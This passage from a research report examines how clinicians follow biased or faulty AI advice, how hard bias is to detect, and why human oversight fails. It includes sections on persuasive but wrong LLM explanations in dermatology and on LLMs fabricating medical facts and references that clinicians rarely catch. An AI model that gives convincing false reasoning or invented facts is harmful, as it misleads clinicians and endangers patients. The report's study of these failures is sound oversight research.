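The summaries stated race explicitly, and Adam and colleagues accept that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed prejudice in participants who had no AI advice. The decision also differs considerably from a diagnosis. Its closest hospital equivalent is probably deciding whether to restrain a patient or call a security guard.

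### Explaining the advice

One proposed remedy is to show clinicians why a model gave its answer, so that they can reject bad reasoning. The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible. About half of the clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment therefore saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's estimate.

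The researchers made the flaws easy to spot. The "pneumonia" estimates in the age-biased version came from a model trained to predict age, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The weight-biased model's heatmaps highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a heatmap that highlights the bones should make a clinician suspicious.

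Accuracy with the biased models was only 2.3 percentage points higher among clinicians who saw heatmaps, and the data were compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Jabbour accounts for this by saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap marks a place on the image without giving a reason. A clinician who sees the spine highlighted could take it for a glitch, or for a sign of disease that only a computer can detect. Radiologists might have read the heatmaps better than these clinicians, whose main job is treatment.

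LLMs can give reasons in words, which are easier to follow. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with other kinds in 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Each layperson classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

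| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. That is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

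These figures also give a rough estimate of the effect of a biased AI. Suppose a tool is right for 90% of photographs of light skin and 60% of photographs of dark skin, and people react to its answers as they did in this study. With LLM explanations, their accuracy would rise by about 10 points on light skin (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 21.1) and fall by 0.4 points on dark skin. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in general, using a model trained to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, so they did not test this scenario.

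Primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it.

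That conclusion may be too generous to the doctors, because they would have got few of these cases right without the AI. Each saw two or three photographs with a wrong AI prediction. At their average unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have got about 0.3 of those right (2.5 × 11.5%). By contrast, the hospital clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment started at 73% accuracy and dropped 11 percentage points. The dermatology result is therefore weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice on problems they can usually solve.

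Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but their measure of deference is flawed. They classed people as deferential if all their correct answers were on images the AI also got right, which would include someone who ignored the AI completely but didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong.

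LLM explanations raised doctors' accuracy the least, by 17.7 points, compared with about 26 for a prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made doctors' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. But when doctors saw the AI's answer and an LLM explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher than when they answered first. Their final accuracy was about the same in either order.

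### Instructions, flags and options

The biased advice in the hotline experiment was worded as an instruction, "our model thinks you should call for police help". Adam and colleagues gave other participants the same model's output as a description, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". These participants saw no flag when the model would have recommended medical help.

| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
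|---|---|---|
| African American men compared with white men | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Calls where the model pointed to the police compared with other calls | 2.82 | 0.87 |

Neither gap between groups was statistically significant with the flag, and Adam and colleagues conclude that describing the risk let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is less certain for race. The confidence interval for African American men was 0.76 to 1.65 with the flag, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the instruction, so the flag may have weakened the racial bias without removing it. The last row is stronger evidence, because clinicians clearly followed the biased instruction but showed no sign of following the biased flag.

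Softer phrasing also weakened the effect of good advice. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, but a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. It is unclear why unbiased flags influenced clinicians and biased ones did not. The biased model flagged more people overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this unreasonable. If so, a model that flagged too many Black men and too few white men, but a normal number of people overall, might have influenced them.

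A later experiment complicates the advice to describe instead of instruct. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care doctors on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors decided how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The AI's advice was often poor in these cases, but the study measured the effect of wrong advice in general and did not compare groups of patients.

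| What the doctor saw | Decisions rated optimal | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who got a single recommendation did significantly better than those who got options to avoid, and far better than they would have by always following it. None of the three formats differed significantly from having no AI. Doctors given a single recommendation chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, whereas doctors without AI chose the same plan in 8.0%. Poor advice influenced them about as much as good advice did. But when the recommendation was poor, they often seemed to start from it and choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with a little less fluid. Those neighbouring plans were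 much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

Sivaraman and colleagues think a clear recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider the case, while several options at once took up their attention. A few doctors' comments support this. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Another was frustrated by opposing recommendations with similar confidence.

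The two experiments are compatible. The hotline participants had only two choices, so they could not partly follow a recommendation to call the police. The sepsis doctors had at least 14 choices, and bad advice was often close to a good treatment. The sepsis experiment also didn't test a plain description of risk. Designers can conclude that wording matters, but not yet that less direct advice is generally safer.

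### Fair advice that widened a gap

Care can become less equal even when the AI is equally accurate for everyone. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors tried to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs, then saw an AI suggestion and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. The standard AI was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones.

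In one study, dermatologists and primary care doctors working without AI were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. On the eight main diseases, the standard AI raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care doctors from 13% to 22%. However, it widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points among primary care doctors. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

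A hypothetical example shows how correct AI advice can widen the gap in a doctor's accuracy between light and dark skin. A doctor looks at 100 photographs of each. In each set, the AI correctly diagnoses 40 cases that the doctor had missed. The doctor recognises that the AI is right in 20 of those cases on light skin but only 12 on dark skin, having seen fewer examples of disease on dark skin. The doctor's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points on light skin and 12 on dark skin, so the gap grows by 8 points.

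Groh and colleagues similarly suggest that generalists may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin even before they had AI help, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. By this report's definition, the AI had no meaningful algorithmic bias. The extra inequality arose when doctors used the AI, so an audit of the software alone would have missed the problem.

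Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with AI help, from about 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points among laypeople and from 4.6 to 2.9 among primary care doctors. The doctors' gap was not statistically significant with or without AI help, so the evidence that it shrank is weak.

Xu and colleagues attribute the different results to the quality of the AI. The doctors in their study used a tool that was right about 79% of the time. Groh's team had also tested a version of its AI that was right 84% of the time, because the researchers had replaced many of its wrong suggestions with correct ones. According to Xu and colleagues, that version reduced the gap among primary care doctors as well. If they are right, a mediocre tool can make care less equal even while improving the average diagnosis. A hospital would need to test a tool with the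 doctors who will use it, because it may affect dermatologists and generalists differently.

Wrong suggestions also had a small effect in Groh's experiment. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with an incorrect suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But again, the primary care doctors seldom had a correct diagnosis to replace. When all three of a doctor's own diagnoses and the AI's suggestion were wrong, primary care doctors adopted the suggestion as their leading diagnosis 14% of the time and dermatologists 10%.

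Doctors made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when the button for doing so was at the bottom of the list instead of the top. Because the suggestions were helpful on average, the accuracy of their leading diagnoses fell by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 points among primary care doctors.

### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

A biased system may still influence people after it is switched off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments with 565 psychology students and online volunteers, none recruited as clinicians. They taught participants to diagnose an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For some participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the others it meant the patient was healthy.

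The task was easy, and people who worked alone rarely made mistakes. The simulated AI gave the right answer for every mixture of cells except the one with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. This error was systematic but was not related to any social group.

In the second experiment, participants who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of those images, while participants without it misclassified 6%. After the researchers took the AI away, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the group that had never used it. Participants who had used the AI also tended to repeat its mistake on new images that were exactly half dark and half light, for which they had never received a recommendation.

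The third experiment tested whether people would be protected if they practised alone first:

| Order of work | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

Practice did not protect participants in this experiment from following bad AI advice. People who had classified the difficult images almost perfectly got more than a third of them wrong once the AI recommended the wrong answer. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing mistakes was not enough to stop people from copying them.

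Participants moved straight from one phase to the next, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last for a week. They also had one simple rule to go on, while doctors have years of training. Finding out later that a diagnosis was wrong could correct a doctor's habit, but the doctor may never hear what happened to the patient. Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors lasted because participants had learned a new rule from the AI or needed time to start paying full attention again.

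A little evidence comes from outside this invented task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI became more biased themselves in a range of non-medical tasks. If the same happens in hospitals, replacing a model that underrates women's pain would not immediately change the judgement of doctors who had worked with it for years.

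### Which experiments tested bias against a group

Only some of these experiments tested clinicians, and fewer still gave them advice that was worse for one group of patients.

| Experiment | Participants | Where the AI went wrong | Compared results between patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Patients aged 80 or over, patients with a high body mass index, or filtered X-rays | Not in the main results |
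| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians, 516 non-experts | African American and Muslim men | Yes |
| Groh and colleagues | 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care doctors | No particular group | Yes, by skin tone |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 laypeople, 153 primary care doctors, 320 medical students | No particular group | Yes, by skin tone |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 critical care doctors | Complex cases | No |
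| Vicente and Matute | 565 students and online volunteers | One type of image | No |

Only the hotline experiment showed that unequal advice made clinicians' decisions unequal, and it did not involve a diagnosis or a treatment. The respiratory failure experiment used realistic medical cases and found that clinicians followed bad advice even when the X-ray and blood results contradicted it. Together, the two experiments make it likely that a clinician reviewing an algorithm's advice would leave a substantial part of its bias uncorrected. They don't establish how large a part, because that would also depend on how hard the case is and whether the clinician has already formed an opinion.

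The sepsis experiment suggests that clinicians don't automatically accept AI advice. The single recommendation that some doctors received was usually not the best option available, and they often chose something better. Nobody has shown that doctors would do this equally well for every group of patients, and Groh's results on skin tone suggest that some would not.

The biases in the first two experiments were also cruder than most real ones. Jabbour's age-biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over. A real model might wrongly give that rating to 30% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. It would mislead clinicians less often, but each wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

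## Why a pattern of bias is hard to see one patient at a time

Suppose a screening tool misses 30% of the ill patients in one group and 20% in another. A doctor who examines everyone carefully may catch some of the missed cases and protect those patients. But the doctor can't tell from any single case that the tool is biased, because it misses ill people in both groups. The bias is a difference between two miss rates, which can be measured only across many patients.

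### How many patients it takes

Among ten ill patients from each group, the tool misses an average of three in the first group and two in the second. But chance varies both numbers so much that, about 40% of the time, the tool will miss at least as many patients in the group it serves better. A doctor who followed all 20 patients would have little reason to suspect bias.

Before they test for a gap, statisticians decide how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% significance level with 80% power. If there is no gap, the test wrongly reports one 5% of the time, and if there is a gap of the expected size, the test finds it 80% of the time. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of patients this requires. With two groups of equal size, the example works out as follows:

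ill patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The first bracket comes from the chosen significance level and power. The second reflects how much the two miss rates vary by chance, and the third is the difference between them.

Only ill patients count toward a tool's miss rate, because a tool cannot miss a disease in someone who doesn't have it. If 10% of patients have the disease, it takes 2,900 patients per group to find 290 ill ones. A doctor who sees 20 patients a week from the smaller group needs 145 weeks, almost three years, to see that many. The doctor also has to find out whether each patient had the disease and tally the tool's misses by group. A hospital network with 50 such doctors sees 2,900 of these patients in about three weeks.

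The doctor's task is a little easier if the other group is much larger, because its miss rate is then known quite precisely. In that case about 165 ill patients from the smaller group are enough, which still takes 19 months. Most other changes to the example make the task harder:

| What the doctor is trying to detect | Ill patients needed per group | All patients needed per group | Time at this doctor's clinic |
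|---|---|---|---|
| 30% missed against 20%, disease in 10% of patients | 290 | 2,900 | 2.8 years |
| The same gap, but only among women, who are half of the smaller group | 290 | 2,900 | 5.6 years |
| 25% missed against 20%, disease in 10% of patients | 1,090 | 10,900 | 10.5 years |
| 30% missed against 20%, disease in 1% of patients | 290 | 29,000 | 28 years |

These figures apply to a doctor who already knows which group to watch. Someone who compares ten pairs of groups has ten chances of a false alarm, and needs a stricter test to keep the overall risk near 5%. The simplest correction raises the number needed in the first row from 290 ill patients per group to about 490.

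Even a large dataset can hold too few people from a small group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a kidney injury dataset of 20,413 patients, of whom 508 were Asian. If one in ten of those 508 had the condition, the dataset would include about 51 ill Asian patients, perhaps 25 of them women. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* grouped patients only by combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, and still left out any combination that made up less than 0.1% of the population.

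### When finding no gap proves little

A hospital that tests too few patients will often find no significant difference and conclude that the tool is fair. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, call this a mistake because the test may have had little chance of finding a bias. They propose that researchers first decide how large a difference they would accept, then check whether the data can rule out anything larger.

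Under one illustrative standard, a tool is acceptable if the share of ill patients it catches in the disadvantaged group is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the share in the other group. Even if a tool works equally well for both groups, a study needs about 3,100 patients in total to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool meets this standard when 10% of patients have the disease, and 30,700 when 1% do. One comparison covered 1,465 lung cancer patients, but only about 6% had Asian ancestry, and a quarter of all patients had the mutation that the AI was looking for. At that rate, roughly 22 Asian patients would have had the mutation, too few to show that the AI detected it equally well in Asian patients and others.

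Whether a tool appears biased also depends on the measure used. A tool that catches 75% of ill patients in one group and 90% in the other passes this rule, since 75 ÷ 90 is 0.83. But it misses 25% of ill patients in the first group and 10% in the second, so its miss rate is two and a half times as high in the first group. Watson and colleagues chose the rule to make their work comparable with other studies, and say that how large a difference is acceptable should be a clinical and ethical decision.

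Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make a similar point about automated fairness checks, which they tested on synthetic patients. When a check finds no bias, there may be none, the check may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and the report looks the same in each case.

### Doctors often never learn the outcome

All of these calculations require knowing who was really ill, which is hardest to find out for the patients a tool misses. When the tool flags someone, the doctor usually orders a further test, which shows whether the flag was right. But if the tool clears someone who is ill, there may be no further test, and the disease goes undiagnosed.

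If a doctor misses an illness, another may find it later without telling the first. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues interviewed 38 doctors at two US teaching hospitals about 618 patients they had taken over from other doctors (*Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, 2020). The new and earlier doctors had been in touch after the handover about only 107 of these patients (17%). The new doctor had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan for 169 patients, but had not contacted the earlier doctor about 119 of them.

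The interviews took place about four days after the handover, so some doctors may have got in touch later. The earlier doctor could also have looked up the patient's record. The study did not involve AI, but if the doctor in the first example learned the outcome for only 17% of patients, detecting the 10-point gap would take about 16 years instead of three.

Learning how patients fared is especially hard in emergency departments because patients leave within hours. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, report that no system routinely tells emergency clinicians what happened to their patients. One doctor they observed carried a list of patients to look up later, and another gave older patients a personal phone number. Ambulance services have the same difficulty. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients'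 diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 95.4% of respondents said they would use an official way to learn the hospital's diagnosis.

Strauss and colleagues built a tool that shows doctors which of their patients died in hospital, needed a higher level of care within 24 hours or returned within 72 hours. The 12 doctors who tried it found this information much easier to get than before. The tool would not show them a cancer that another hospital diagnosed a year later.

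The outcomes that do reach a doctor can also be misleading. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that patients may avoid a doctor whose error harmed them, and that hospitals now do few autopsies, so some errors are never discovered. This could hide a bias if patients in the group the tool serves worse are less likely to come back. Suppose the tool misses 30 of 100 ill patients in that group and 20 of 100 in the other. If the doctor learns of 15 misses in the first group and 18 in the second, the tool appears to work better for the group it serves worse.

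### Physicians who saw every outcome

Better feedback can help. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment in which 125 Dutch medical interns diagnosed chest X-rays. Those who were told whether their answers were right became better at judging when to be confident, especially if they also got an explanation. However, the interns did not use AI, and the experiment measured errors in general rather than bias.

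Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians complete feedback on patients whom an AI had wrongly classified. They recruited the physicians online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether they recovered.

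The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients given it | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
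| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients given it | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for the patients the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, their average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, yet they had withheld a useful drug from 44% of them.

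The physicians' own decisions may have made the labels look correct. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. The useful comparison was between treated patients only, and 70% of them recovered under either label. The same mistake can happen in a real clinic if an algorithm steers treatment away from a group and doctors then take that group's worse results as evidence that the algorithm was right.

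This cannot explain the second experiment, where both types of patient recovered at the same rate. Many physicians apparently gave the drug, saw most patients recover and credited the drug, without comparing these patients with the untreated ones, who recovered just as often.

The physicians arguably had good reason to trust the AI, because they knew nothing else about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate sensible deference from a failure to learn. The first experiment supports this defence, because a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how well the drug worked. The defence is less convincing in the second experiment. Across 60 patients, the observed benefit of a useless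 drug would usually have been within about 25 percentage points of zero, but the physicians rated it at 47 and 68 out of 100.

In a hospital, doctors also know a patient's history and can choose among more than two options, so the size of the effect may be different there. The experiments measured the effect of a wrong classification in general, not bias against a demographic group, since the labels had no connection with age, sex or race. Still, in the first experiment, the wrong classification led physicians to withhold an effective drug about four times as often from one type of patient as from the other, for no medical reason.

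### An AI that was always wrong

A second experiment tested whether physicians notice when an AI stops working. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. npj Digital Medicine published the study on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and Neely (2026) summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

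The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

By the last stage every answer from the AI was wrong, so a physician who always followed it would have scored zero. The physicians' accuracy was 58%, so they rejected its answer more often than not. Many of them seem to have disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had broken down. A doctor who does this may protect their own patient but won't report the fault, and the next doctor will use the same broken tool.

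Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a method called cognitive forcing that should make disagreements easier to notice. It did not improve performance. In the final stage, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely does not report whether the difference was statistically significant, and with only 48 physicians some of it may be chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that judging first is enough to reveal a faulty system.

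The task involved a single skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. In the last stage, the researchers mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw, which may have made the sounds harder to judge even without the AI. Like Vinas and colleagues, they tested errors in general and did not make the AI worse for one group of patients than for others.

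### Whether bias is easier to notice than a breakdown

Bias against a group should arguably be easier to notice. A doctor can see a patient's age and often knows about earlier scandals over biased software. A crude bias also leaves an obvious pattern. Within a day or two, a doctor on a ward for older patients might become suspicious of the age-biased pneumonia model that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

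Subtler biases take far more patients to detect than a complete breakdown does. If a tool is normally right 90% of the time, three wrong answers in a row should happen by chance only once in 1,000 sets of three. A doctor who learned the correct answers would have strong evidence of a complete breakdown after three patients. Detecting the 10-point gap in the first example takes 2,900 patients in each group. Yet most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not report even the breakdown.

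A tool may also have been biased since the day it arrived, so the doctor would never see it get worse. It still gives many correct answers, including for patients in the group it serves worse, and these give the doctor good reason to keep trusting it. The doctor's own expectations can hide the bias too. A doctor who already assumes that young women with chest pain are anxious will not be surprised when a tool keeps rating their risk as low.

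A moderate bias is therefore probably much harder for an individual doctor to notice than a breakdown, but this is an inference. To test it, researchers would need to run an experiment in which an AI made more mistakes for one group and the doctors learned every outcome, then ask the doctors what they had noticed.

### What repeated use does to a doctor's judgement

The experiments on biased advice were also short. Jabbour's clinicians saw six cases with AI. A doctor who uses a tool for months might learn where it fails, or might stop checking it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

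One proposal defines four effects that a trial should measure. In an invented example, four groups of doctors are compared at the end of a six-month trial. Doctors who have never used the tool make the right decision 70% of the time, those using it for the first time 80% of the time, and those who have used it throughout 74% of the time. Doctors who have used it throughout but lose access on the last day are right 66% of the time.

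| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after long use against no use | −4 points |

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out why, because the figures can be the same whether doctors follow the tool blindly or have started to ignore it.

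A common type of trial switches the AI on or off at random for each decision. Each doctor uses it for perhaps half of the cases, and so forms less of a habit than one who uses it all day. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing doctors instead of decisions. Some doctors always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and others stop at different times. Researchers can estimate all four effects by comparing these doctors at the same point in the trial.

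However, the new design needs many doctors. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed at least 175 to estimate the global effect more accurately than the common design when past use strongly influenced doctors' behaviour, and at least 833 when that influence was half as strong.

The paper does not compare groups of patients, but its model of automation bias implies that long use of a tool can make doctors more accurate for two groups while widening the gap between them. Suppose doctors choose between two options, and long use makes them agree with the tool 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. If the tool is right for 90% of patients in group A, the doctors' accuracy there rises by 16 points (18 points from following correct advice, minus 2 from following wrong advice). If it is right for 60% in group B, their accuracy rises by only 4 points (12 minus 8),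 so the gap between the groups grows by 12 points.

Wang and Baiocchi also model doctors who lose trust in a tool each time it makes a mistake. They note that this model assumes doctors find out quickly when the tool is wrong. Their model of automation bias doesn't need this assumption, because in it doctors come to agree with the tool more just by using it. In a clinic where doctors seldom learn their patients' outcomes, they are therefore more likely to grow reliant on the tool than to lose trust in it.

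## Over-reliance, lost skill and the legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors who rely on a tool can still reject its advice, but they may trust it too much to check it, may have lost the skill to check it, or may fear a lawsuit if they disagree with it. Nearly all the research on these problems measures errors in general, not advice that is worse for one group of patients.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

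In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who have studied the weaknesses of LLMs can still be misled by them. NEJM AI published the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in April 2026. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

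Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

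| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The first row is the trial's main result, though some summaries quote only the second.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the six cases in the second group had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the drop on the other three averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Among those who did, the drop on the flawed cases may have been about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7).

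But wrong advice may not have caused all of that drop, because the comparison group received correct advice. Suppose doctors score 70% without help, 90% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. A trial like this one would find a difference of 28 points, although wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores by only 8. The other 20 points would come from the benefit of correct advice in the comparison group. The trial had no group without AI, so its results can't be used to separate these two effects.

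Other experiments did include people working without AI, and wrong advice still did harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while the correct ones did not significantly help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

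Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
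|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong 30% of the time. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a product with that error rate, and radiologists might react differently to rarer errors.

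Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. To check whether doctors were copying its assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. However, the researchers had not planted errors in PreA's output, so the trial did not test whether doctors would catch them. If PreA's assessments were mostly sound, doctors who copied them and doctors who thought for themselves would have written similar notes.

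### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information misleads doctors, so the effect may not depend on the information coming from a machine. If they are right, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial measured.

Researchers could settle this with another control group of doctors, who would get the same wrong recommendations but be told that a human colleague wrote them. If scores fell by 14 points in both groups, the objection would be correct. If they fell by 14 points in the AI group and 6 in the colleague group, doctors' greater trust in the AI would account for the other 8 points. A group given no advice would show how much of each drop came from the wrong advice and how much from the lack of correct advice.

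The answer matters for choosing a remedy. Lessons about AI can correct a special trust in machines, but if doctors are too easily swayed by any second opinion, they need a better way of checking all of them. (The same team has since tested behavioural nudges, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

The answer matters less for the patient, who gets the wrong diagnosis either way. A doctor with a biased belief may mislead a few colleagues, but an AI tool with the same bias gives the same advice to every doctor in the hospital. It reaches far more patients, so it could do more harm even if doctors trusted it no more than they trust each other.

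### Fabrications that clinicians miss

LLMs sometimes invent medical facts or references, and these read like the rest of the answer. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study from the September 2026 issue of npj Digital Medicine that tested whether junior clinicians could spot such fabrications in GPT-4o's answers during simulated encounters. The clinicians caught 15.8% of the fabrications, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

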